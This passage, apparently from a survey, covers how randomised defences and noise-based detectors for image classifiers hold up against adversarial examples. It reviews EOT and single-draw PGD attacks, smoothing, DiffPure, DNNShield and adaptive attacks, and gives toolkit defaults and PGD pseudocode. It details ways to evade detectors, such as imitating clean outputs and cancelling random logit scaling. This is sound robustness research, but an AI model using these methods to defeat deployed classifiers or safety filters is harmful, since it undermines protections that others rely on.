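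$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

The attacker can therefore estimate the gradient of the average output by averaging the gradients from a few random transformations $t$. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, write the combination with PGD as

$$x^{i+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{i}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x^i)),y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

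At each step, the attacker draws $m$ new random transformations, applies each one to the current image and computes the gradient of the loss through both the transformation and the classifier. The attacker then averages the $m$ gradients and uses the average to take an ordinary PGD step. An attack with $k$ steps needs $k\times m$ gradient computations.

If the boundary is flat, averaging over noisy copies of the input does not improve a full-budget attack. The gradient points the same way at every copy, and a full-budget step in that direction already achieves the highest success rate that the smoothing bound allows.

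Averaging the gradient over the noise helps the attacker when the plain gradient follows fine detail that the noise blurs. Suppose the wrong class leads by $x_1+0.05\sin(100x_2)$. The gradient at the origin is $(1,5)$, which points mostly along $x_2$, even though the sine term can never add more than 0.05 to the lead. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 averages that term to practically zero, so the averaged gradient is $(1,0)$. With an L2 budget of 1.0, a single step along the plain gradient raises the average lead by 0.20, while a step of the same size along the averaged gradient raises it by 1.0.

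Even so, an adversarial example can have a high average loss and rarely fool the classifier. Suppose there are two classes and five equally likely noise draws. An example with a cross-entropy loss of 10 on one draw and 0.1 on the other four has an average loss of 2.08, but it fools the classifier only once in five. An example with a loss of 0.9 on every draw has a lower average and fools the classifier every time. An attack that maximises average loss would choose the first example, because the one very confident error raises the average more than the four failures lower it. OptMargin's penalty avoids this problem because it does not reward extra confidence.

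### The early randomised defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unhelpful to an attacker. They completely defeated six of the seven, including three randomised defences.

The first was the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues. Their own strongest attack had left the Inception-v3 network with 32.8% accuracy, but it used a small, fixed set of arrangements, and Athalye and colleagues found that it fitted those arrangements too closely. Xie and colleagues had rejected an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with an L∞ budget of 0.031 and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An example that was wrong on 90%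 of draws would pass this test only 35% of the time.

The second was the set of image transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues. EOT alone defeated random cropping. Some of the other transformations have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues applied them when computing the output but treated them as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. With the strongest transformation, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

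The third defence, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off neurons in every layer of the network. They had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. An attack that takes many steps, and averages ten gradients at each, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

Besides averaging over the noise, Athalye and colleagues used many steps and the full budget. Xie and colleagues, who designed the defence, had used minimum-norm attacks and the one-step fast gradient sign method. The fall in accuracy therefore does not show how much EOT itself contributed.

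### Attacks with one draw per step

Gao and colleagues answered that question by rerunning published attacks without EOT. They computed each gradient through the randomised defence with a single random draw per step, so the attacker knew about the noise but did not average over it. They covered the three defences above as well as one by Xiao and colleagues and the noise-based test of Roth and colleagues.

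| Defence | Draws per step with EOT | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | 30 | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | 10 | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues | 40 | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

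An attack using 200 ordinary PGD steps broke the defence of Xie and colleagues, which had seemed to require EOT. A test with random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction gave the same result. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255, 50 steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both succeeded 100% of the time when any wrong label counted, and 99.0% of the time when the attack had to produce a chosen label.

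Gao and colleagues explain that a long series of small steps already averages over the randomness. Suppose, in a simple model of one pixel, that a single draw gives the correct direction 60% of the time, the budget is 8/255 and each step is 2/255. The pixel drifts in the correct direction but often moves back, and its long-run average position is 56% of the way to the limit. With steps of 0.5/255, the average position rises to 88%, which takes roughly 80 steps.

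EOT achieves much the same result with a similar amount of computation, by averaging several gradients before each step. If the random error in the gradient is roughly Gaussian, averaging 20 draws makes the direction correct 87% of the time. Even with the larger steps, the pixel then averages 96% of the limit after five or six steps, which take a little over 100 gradients.

The difference grows with the noise. If a single draw is correct 51% of the time, one-draw attacks with steps of 0.5/255 bring the pixel to 22% of the limit on average. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 69%.

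Gao and colleagues saw this difference in their tests of randomised smoothing on ImageNet. Each attack had to produce a chosen wrong label within a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the classifier took a vote over 500 noisy copies. At σ = 0.25, attacks with one draw per step did well if they ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step, although both computed 1,000 gradients.

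Most images survived even the better attack. The smoothing bound does not explain this, because a perturbation within the L∞ budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph can have an L2 norm of 12.2, which is 24 times σ. The remaining accuracy must come either from the network's real robustness or from weakness in the attack.

### The price of stronger noise

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, measured how the number of iterations an attack needs grows with the noise. They attacked 100 ImageNet images, each with a random target label, and recorded the average probability the network gave the target. Without randomness, that probability reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 iterations. The table gives the approximate number of iterations needed to reach 0.6 against two defences that add uniform noise of up to δ to every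 pixel. One is a version of region-based classification, and the other also reduces the number of colour levels.

| Defence | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Region-based classification | 35 | 100 |
| Noise and fewer colour levels | 45 | 140 |

The two noisy defences also increased the distortion needed for highly confident examples. A normalised L2 distance below 0.02 was enough without randomness, but these defences raised it to more than 0.025 at δ = 0.1 and more than 0.035 at δ = 0.2. Sharad and colleagues conclude that none of the defences stops a fully informed attacker, but that they may be useful where the attacker has little time or a tight limit on distortion.

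The extra distortion is a better argument for the defence than the extra computing time. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power and point out that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a classifier more robust. The distortion figures are also somewhat uncertain, because they come from particular attacks and a stronger attack might need less distortion. Sharad and colleagues tested region-based classification on only one noisy copy of each image, without a vote. They argued that a vote would give the same result, but voting can turn a small majority for either side into near certainty.

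Noise also lowers the defender's accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, uniform noise with δ = 0.1 reduced it from 69.7% to 64%, and stronger noise reduced it further.

### Training the network to tolerate the noise

Defenders usually recover this lost accuracy by training the network on noisy images, so that its answers depend less on the noise. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance and argue that it removes the protection the noise provided. If a network gives the same answer with and without the noise, an attack that fools it without the noise must also fool it with the noise.

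The paper proves a version of this claim for a problem whose input is a single number. The two classes have labels −1 and +1, and inputs from each class are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the label. The plain classifier returns the sign of the input. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which shifts the input and adds random variation. A classifier trained on the noisy inputs learns to subtract the shift, and a vote over many draws removes the random variation.

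Their measure of robustness is the share of correctly classified inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. The table uses their formulas with σ = 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of these that survive | Correct under attack |
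|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, noise makes the classifier more robust, and retraining and voting remove the gain. The last column shows the opposite pattern. The noisy classifier without retraining gets the fewest inputs right under attack because, although it keeps a larger share of its correct answers, it has fewer to begin with. In this example, the robustness that retraining removes did not help the defender.

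This also resolves an apparent conflict with the smoothing bound, under which an attacker needs a larger budget against a classifier that handles noise better. Retraining raises accuracy under attack from 60.9% to 63.8%, as expected from the bound, and lowers only the share of initially correct answers that stay correct under attack.

Gao and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One of the defences was BaRT, which applies several random image transformations in succession. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly every time. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks that had to produce a chosen label almost never worked before fine-tuning and worked much more often afterwards. These results exclude images that already counted as successes before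 the attack, so they do not show whether total accuracy under attack rose or fell.

They conclude that random pre-processing appears robust because of the errors it introduces, and that a better defence would have to make attacked images unstable while leaving clean ones stable.

### Filters with conflicting gradients

The defence in *DRIFT* places one of four small filters, chosen at random for each prediction, in front of an existing network. A penalty during training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so averaging them should help an attacker very little.

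Without the penalty, an image transformer kept 76.1% accuracy against a PGD attack that ignored the filters, but only 8.5% against one that averaged over them. With the penalty, it kept 74.7% and 56.7% respectively. A test using only the first attack would have slightly favoured the model without the penalty, even though it was the much weaker defence.

The main results use five EOT draws per step. A separate experiment on the same type of network varied that number.

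| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At a budget of 4/255, accuracy is a third lower with 20 draws than with five, and it was still falling when the experiment stopped. However, because there are only four filters, the attacker can compute the exact average without sampling, by taking one gradient through each filter. This requires one fewer gradient per step than the five-draw attack. All four filters appear in only 23% of five-draw samples but in 99% of 20-draw samples, which may be why the larger samples did so much better.

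*DRIFT* also reports a higher accuracy of 64.2% for this network against an attack that approximates the filters' gradients. The filters have exact gradients, so the approximation only weakens the attack, and the 56.7% figure is more informative.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, a defence by Nie and colleagues, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Ideally, this also removes the attacker's alteration. The process is random and has many steps, so its gradient takes a lot of computation.

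*DRIFT* tested DiffPure on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. With DiffPure in front of a ResNet, accuracy was 67.8% on clean images, 65.4% under a PGD attack that ignored the defence, and 36.4% under PGD with EOT. With the transformer DeiT-S, the figures were 73.6%, 61.6% and 37.6%. DiffPure therefore gave both classifiers much less protection against the attack that averaged over its randomness than against the one that ignored the defence.

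Even the lower figures may be too favourable to the defence. The researchers lacked the memory to run one planned attack through the whole diffusion process. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, left the ResNet with higher accuracy (40.9%) than PGD did, although a collection of strong attacks should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD alone. The defence is also slow, taking 17 seconds to purify one image at the setting used in these tests.

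### Oscillating networks

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, put the randomness inside the network. Its artificial neurons are oscillators that start in random states and influence one another over several time steps. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labelled 86.8% of clean images and 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers, with a budget of 8/255 and 20 EOT draws per step. They quote 71.3% for DiffPure under the same type of test.

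More steps made PGD only slightly stronger. With five draws per step and five random starts, accuracy was 79.8% after 10 steps, 77.9% after 20, 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100.

Habibi and colleagues also tried a simpler attack, which did better. They computed PGD examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on the oscillating network, which labelled only 70.6% correctly. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result, in which the attacker without access does better, as a warning sign that the network's gradients are misleading the attack. Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.8%, and so did less well than the attack with full access, as one would expect if the gradients were informative. They accept that stronger attacks might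 reduce the network's accuracy further. The 70.6% figure is the better upper limit on its robustness.

The randomness does not seem to be responsible for the result. A version with fixed starting states had 85.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 76.8% under attack. The number of dimensions in which each oscillator moves mattered far more. Increasing it from two to four raised clean accuracy to 92.1% and cut accuracy under attack to 0.03%.

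### Making only the confidence random

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) considers an attacker who can query a classifier and see its scores but not its gradients. Its defence multiplies all the logits by a new random positive factor at each query. This never changes the label, but it makes the reported confidence vary widely, so the attacker cannot easily tell whether a small alteration has helped.

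The test of this defence used Square Attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attacker could average the scores from several queries at each of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the attack's success rate against this defence and against three others that add noise elsewhere.

| Defence | 1 query per step | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit scaling, factor 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
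| Logit scaling, factor 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |
| Input noise, strength 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, strength 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Noise added to the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Noise added to internal features | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |

Averaging helped against every defence, but least against logit scaling with the widest range of factors. However, an attacker who sees the scaled logits doesn't need to average, because dividing the top class's lead over the runner-up by its lead over the third-placed class cancels the random factor exactly. The ratio still falls to zero at the boundary, so it can guide the search in place of the raw scores.

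Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has little effect on attacks that use only the predicted label. The defence makes confidence unpredictable, but an adversarial example that fools the plain classifier still fools the defended one on every query, even if the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the next one.

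## Experiments that use noise to detect adversarial examples

A defender who only wants to reject adversarial inputs does not need to find their correct labels. Several defences classify an input with and without noise and reject it if the results differ too much. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are now old. In these tests, adding noise revealed many adversarial examples even when it could not restore their correct labels. But detectors that used a fixed amount of noise often missed very confident examples, and attackers who knew how the detectors worked could evade most of them.

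### Why detection is easier than recovery

Noise can expose an adversarial example without recovering the correct label, because detection requires only that noise change the output more than it would for an ordinary image, while recovery requires that noise make the correct class the most probable one. For instance, if noise moves an example into a third class's region, the label is still wrong but the change reveals the attack.

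A detector that reads the scores does not even need the label to change. Roth and colleagues built a test of this kind. Let $g_i(x)$ be the logit lead of the predicted class over class $i$. The test measures how much of this lead the noise η removes on average:

$$D_i(x)=g_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

It then adjusts $D_i$ for what is normal for that pair of classes and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. Suppose noise typically lowers a clean image's lead by 1 point. If an attacked image's lead falls from 10 to 6, it keeps its wrong label, but the unusually large drop can reveal the attack.

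On CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 8/255, the test flagged 99.1% of attacked images and 0.2% of clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of clean ones. Noise alone did not generally restore the correct label, but a second classifier trained on the changes in score could usually infer it, which raised accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

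Depth still helps an attacker against a detector that checks whether any noise draw changes the label. In the flat-boundary example with σ = 0.25, noise changes the label of a minimum-norm example on half the draws, so at least one of 11 draws almost always changes it. For the full-budget example, at least one of 11 draws changes the label only 22% of the time. The clean image has exactly the same rate, so the detector cannot distinguish the two with any number of draws.

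### Scaling the noise to the confidence

In *DNNShield*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) studied defences that introduce small errors into the network's calculations. They recreated one that uses imprecise multiplication circuits and another that switches between levels of numerical precision. For comparison, they included feature squeezing, which removes fine detail from the input, and Dhillon and colleagues' method of randomly dropping neurons. They attacked two ImageNet networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, with the Carlini-Wagner attack and the closely related elastic-net attack, at several values of κ.

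Their measure of confidence is the Z-score of the top logit, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average logit:

$$z(x)=\frac{\max_i Z(x)_i-\text{mean}_i\,Z(x)_i}{\text{sd}_i\,Z(x)_i}$$

Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this score unchanged, so it avoids one defect of κ. But with $n$ classes it cannot exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 31.6 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and 3 for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10. One altered photograph scored 4.18, and a more heavily altered version that still looked unchanged scored 12.

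Most of the earlier defences worked fairly well on examples with low or medium confidence, but on the most confident examples, most restored the correct label less than 20% of the time. Detection worked much better at low confidence, but the detection rate also fell below 50% when the score was above 8.

Larger errors did not solve the problem. When Samavatian and colleagues injected errors directly into the networks' activations, fixed error rates below 50% detected few adversarial examples. A rate of 100% detected most of them but also flagged 80% of clean images.

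DNNShield instead sets the amount of error separately for each image. It runs the unmodified network first, then runs it again with some of the weights dropped. The limit on how many weights it may drop rises with the confidence of the first prediction. In each filter (a group of weights that responds to one pattern), it drops a random share of the weights up to that limit, starting with the smallest. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of softmax probabilities. It accepts the image if the total is very small and flags it as adversarial if the total is very large. For totals in between, it repeats the random run up to eight times and averages the results, and it accepts the image if the average is still inconclusive.

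This works because confident clean images tolerate more error than unconfident ones. Samavatian and colleagues justify the idea with the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues, but that formula requires the class probabilities under noise, which differ from the unmodified network's softmax confidence. Their measurements support the idea better, because at high noise levels the network's outputs changed much less for confident clean images than for equally confident adversarial ones.

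The table gives detection rates for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack with one choice of target label. The higher κ required alterations about four to six times as large.

| Detector | VGG16, κ = 10 | VGG16, κ = 70 | ResNet50, κ = 30 | ResNet50, κ = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 6% | 89% | 48% |
| Imprecise multiplication | 68% | 7% | 11% | 0% |
| DNNShield | 91% | 84% | 100% | 89% |

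Confident examples also weakened DNNShield, but far less than the other two. Samavatian and colleagues report that it detected an average of 86% of adversarial examples on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, while wrongly flagging 6% of clean images. Feature squeezing averaged 55% and 79% on the same models. For DNNShield, the unweighted averages of the 14 attack settings in their table are about 90% and 94%, higher than the averages they report, so they presumably weighted the settings or included others.

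A false alarm rate of 6% is high if attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, DNNShield flags about 61 inputs in every 1,000, and on average fewer than one of them is an attack.

### Whether DNNShield was first

In *DNNShield*, Samavatian and colleagues say they are the first to show that high-confidence adversarial examples respond differently to approximation errors. This is wrong as a claim about random disturbances in general, because Cao and Gong showed in 2017 that confident examples defeat region-based classification. *DNNShield* cites their paper, as well as Sharma and Chen's 2018 paper *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*.

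Detection also had a precedent in two 2018 papers, one by Lu and colleagues and one by Athalye and colleagues. Yang, Chen and colleagues note in *ML-LOO* (2019) that both found one well-known detector performed poorly when the confidence of the adversarial examples varied. These papers did not test errors in a network's arithmetic or adjust such errors to each input's confidence, so a narrower claim may still stand.

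### Examples that are too confident or too stable

The imprecise multiplication defence flagged 29% of clean images on VGG16 and 19% on ResNet50, but only 7% and 0% of the most confident attacked images in the table. By this measure, the attacked images were more stable than the clean ones. Xing and colleagues reported a similar effect, false stability, for CLIP in 2025. An attacker who goes too far past the decision boundary can therefore produce an example that stands out for being too stable, rather than too unstable like a minimum-norm example.

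Roth and colleagues' test can catch both kinds. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain why by splitting $D_i$ into its two terms. A minimum-norm example starts with almost no lead, and noise might turn that into a deficit of 4, so $D_i$ is about 4. Noise might cut a PGD example's lead from 40 to 25, which leaves its label unchanged but makes $D_i$ 15, because a very large lead can shrink more. This may explain why Roth and colleagues detected strong attacks more often than weak ones.

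In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) measured how well the test detects confident adversarial examples. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with κ = 50 and an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the detection rate when the test flags 1% of clean images. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the first column is the standard deviation of the noise.

| Noise | Confident examples | Same, averaged over noise | Examples that resemble clean images |
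|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 29.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 96.6% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 96.9% | 77.6% | 0.0% |

A noise level of 10 turns most pixels pure black or pure white, and no classifier could recover a label from the result. The average noisy output then barely depends on the picture, so $D_i$ mostly measures the size of the original lead. This is probably why averaging over the noise almost defeated the test at a noise level of 0.1 but not at 10. Averaging makes the wrong label more stable, but it does not reduce an abnormally large lead to a normal size.

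### Testing for stability and closeness together

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, check for two properties of natural images: random noise rarely changes their labels, but a gradient-based attack can change them in very few steps.

Their detector first measures how much Gaussian noise changes the softmax probabilities, then attacks the input and counts the steps needed to change the label. A minimum-norm example should fail the noise test, and an example that withstands noise should fail the boundary test because it lies too deep in the wrong class's region. He, Li and Song's detector, which had 90.4% accuracy, also used distances to the boundary, but measured them in random directions.

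Yu and colleagues attacked the detector on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a method designed to pass both tests. The L∞ budget was 0.1, which is often large enough to distort the picture visibly. The table gives the detection rates for a PGD version of the attack at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the image. Each detector's thresholds flag 20% of clean images.

| Learning rate | Noise test | Boundary test (chosen label) | Combined detector |
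|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As the attack got better at passing the noise test, it did worse on the boundary test. The combined detector sometimes did worse than its best single test, because each test had to flag fewer images to keep the overall false alarm rate at 20%. Its lowest detection rate was 49%, well above the 20% that random flagging would achieve, while feature squeezing detected less than 1%. But at that rate, about half the adversarial images still got past the detector, even though it also flagged one clean image in five.

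The lowest detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 37.4%. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise of only σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 on ImageNet, so clean images were less reliably stable. Checking a clean image took about five seconds on either dataset.

The detector caught a smaller share of adversarial examples when the attacker had a larger budget, even if the attacker did not know about the detector. When set to flag 5% of clean ImageNet images, it caught 98.1% of examples from an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss at a budget of 0.03, but only 57.0% at 0.1.

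### Training a network to be unsure

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, detect adversarial examples without adding noise. They train a network to be less confident the more an attacker has altered the image, then reject any input whose confidence is too low. For $K$ classes, the target probabilities for an adversarial training image are

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,e_y+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

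where $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. With ten classes and ρ = 10, an alteration of one tenth of the budget gives the correct class a target of 41%. At half the budget, the target is 10.1%, hardly more than an even split between the ten classes.

The network also tends to have low confidence outside the training budget, so it can reject larger alterations and those measured in other norms. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains the network to be confident throughout the budget, and Stutz and colleagues suspect that this is why attackers can often find confident errors just beyond it.

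An attack that only just crosses the boundary is of little use against this defence, because two tied classes can each have a probability of at most 50%, and a strict confidence threshold rejects the input. Maximising the cross-entropy loss can also fail, because the loss is high but the confidence is low when the correct class gets 2% and two wrong classes get 49% each. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained and tested their network with attacks that maximise the probability of the most likely wrong class. They report better robustness than ordinary adversarial training against types of attack not used in training, and better accuracy on clean images.

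### Attacks of mixed confidence

If adversarial examples can stand out by being too shallow or too confident, those in between should be the hardest to detect. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by choosing κ at random between 1 and 29 for each image, which gave the adversarial images roughly the same range of confidence as clean ones.

The ML-LOO detector masks one input value at a time and records how much the network's output changes. These changes vary more widely for adversarial images. The difference is harder to see in the final output for high-confidence adversarial images, so ML-LOO also measures changes in the middle layers. ML-LOO was compared with three older detectors. Two use the network's internal features, and the third combines such features with random dropping of neurons.

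The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. All four detectors were trained on the mixed examples.

| Detector | κ = 0 | κ from 1 to 29 | κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density and neuron dropping | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
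| Mahalanobis distance | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

The middle two detectors had scored 0.990 and 0.962 when trained and tested on the standard Carlini-Wagner attack. Mixing the confidence levels reduced both scores to about 0.65. ML-LOO did better, but it caught only 42% of the mixed-confidence examples at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images.

High confidence made the examples easier to detect in this experiment, whereas it made them harder to detect with the earlier defences in *DNNShield*. Those defences mostly checked whether the label changed, while these detectors learned from examples and could use unusual confidence as a sign of an attack. The results at κ = 0 were probably poor because the mixed training set contained no examples right at the boundary.

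### Attacks adapted to the detectors

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including the tests of Roth and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, and circumvented all of them. Almost all had already been tested by their designers against attacks meant to take the defence into account. When Roth and colleagues tried an attack that averaged over the noise, their test still detected 71.4% of the examples. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the detection rate to 0%, below the false alarm rate on clean images, with examples that were classified about as confidently and as stably as ordinary images.

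Hosseini and colleagues independently reached a similar result. At most 2.2% of their adversarial examples were detected, even with 5% of clean images flagged. Training a new detector on these examples raised the detection rate to 62.7%, but an attack adapted to that detector reduced it to 1.7%. Repeatedly retraining a detector against new attacks achieved a rate of only 2.9%. Instability and excess confidence are therefore by-products of common attacks, and an adversarial example need not have either.

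Samavatian and colleagues later developed DNNShield and tested it against attackers who knew about the defence. Some of these attacks tried to imitate the output of a clean image. With moderate emphasis on imitation, DNNShield detected 95% of the examples on VGG16 and 84% on ResNet50. With more emphasis, it detected 81% and 39%, but the alterations were clearly visible and only 58% and 31% of attempts fooled the undefended networks. An attack that averaged over DNNShield's variable noise produced no successful examples.

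These results are encouraging but do not establish that DNNShield is robust. Samavatian and colleagues took the idea for their imitation attack from Tramèr and colleagues, who warn against reusing an attack on a new defence without redesigning it.

Noise-based detectors may work better on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues expect that their attack, which imitates ordinary images, would probably fail on such a network because the network's scores are much harder to manipulate. They leave open whether a different attack would succeed.

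## How robustness toolkits implement confident attacks

Most researchers take their attacks from a toolkit, so its default settings often determine how confident the adversarial examples are. In attacks with a logit margin κ, the default is usually zero, which produces examples that are barely misclassified. PGD normally uses the full perturbation budget, but early releases of Foolbox had it search for the smallest budget that succeeded. That search very probably explains why noise so easily restored the correct classification of Dziedzic and Krishnan's PGD examples.

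### Default settings

The table covers four toolkits (Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART), Carlini's own code, and AutoAttack. APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, adjusts its step size automatically.

| Toolkit | Attack | Goal | Margin setting | Other defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini's code (elastic-net version) | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Minimum norm | CONFIDENCE = 0 | 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps |
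| CleverHans (TensorFlow version) | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Minimum norm | confidence = 0 | 5 rounds of up to 1,000 steps |
| Foolbox, current | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Minimum norm | confidence = 0 | 9 rounds of up to 10,000 steps |
| Torchattacks, current | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Minimum norm | kappa = 0 | 50 steps, with c fixed at 1 |
| Foolbox, current | DeepFool | Minimum norm | none | up to 50 steps, 2% overshoot |
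| Foolbox 1.8.0 | PGD | Minimum norm | none | searches for ε, stops at first wrong label |
| Foolbox, current | PGD | Fixed budget | none | 40 steps, no early stopping |
| Torchattacks, current | APGD | Fixed budget | none | 10 steps, one noise draw per step |
| ART | APGD | Fixed budget | none | 5 random starts |
| AutoAttack, standard | Targeted APGD | Fixed budget | none | one noise draw per step |

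The "confidence" setting is a difference between logits, not a probability. A user who enters 0.9 hoping for a 90% confident error gets a logit margin of 0.9, which with two classes corresponds to a probability of only 71%. Foolbox's documentation describes the setting as controlling the gap between the example and the decision boundary, but the same logit margin can correspond to very different distances on different networks.

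The toolkits also run the Carlini-Wagner attack for very different numbers of steps. Foolbox allows up to 90,000 in total, and CleverHans' *attacks module* allows up to 5,000. Torchattacks takes 50 and does not search for the constant $c$ in the attack's objective.

Fixing $c$ makes the attack depend on the scale of the logits. Suppose the correct class's lead falls by $g$ for each unit of distance. At size $r$, moving slightly further lowers the penalty by $cg$ per unit and raises the squared size by $2r$ per unit, so the attack stops at $r = cg/2$ unless it reaches the boundary first. With $c=1$ and $g=0.4$, it stops at 0.2 and fails on an image 0.5 from the boundary. Multiplying all the logits by ten would leave the network's labels unchanged but make the attack succeed.

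In *l2_attack.py* from Carlini (2016), the option "abort_early" ends a round if the loss has improved by less than 0.01% over the last tenth of the permitted steps. The Foolbox documentation instead describes it as ending a round as soon as the attack finds an adversarial example. If Foolbox's code follows that description, the attack takes no further steps in that round to improve the example, though it still tries other values of $c$. The option is on by default in Foolbox and CleverHans and off in this version of Carlini's code.

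None of the Foolbox attacks in the table has an argument for averaging over random draws, so a user must build the averaging into the model. The APGD attack in adversarial-attacks-pytorch has one, but it defaults to one draw per step and only ten steps. Gao and colleagues found that attacks with one draw per step worked well when run for many more than ten steps.

### PGD with and without early stopping

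One line in the PGD loop decides whether the attack stops at the first wrong label:

```
function PGD(x, y, ε, α, steps, stop_early):
    x_adv = x + random start within ε
    repeat steps times:
        if stop_early and label(x_adv) ≠ y:
            return x_adv
        x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(gradient of loss at x_adv)
        clip every pixel to within ε of x, and to [0, 1]
    return x_adv
```

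An attack with early stopping ends as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. Unless the random start was already misclassified, the classifier labelled the image correctly one step earlier, so the boundary is at most one step away. On CIFAR-10, a step of 2/255 per pixel measures up to 0.43 in L2, so large steps can still leave the example fairly far past the boundary.

The label check is also unreliable if the classifier is randomised. Suppose every image along the attack's path fools the classifier on 10% of noise draws. Over 40 checks, the chance of seeing at least one wrong label is 98.5%, so the attack will usually stop at an image that the classifier labels correctly on 90% of draws.

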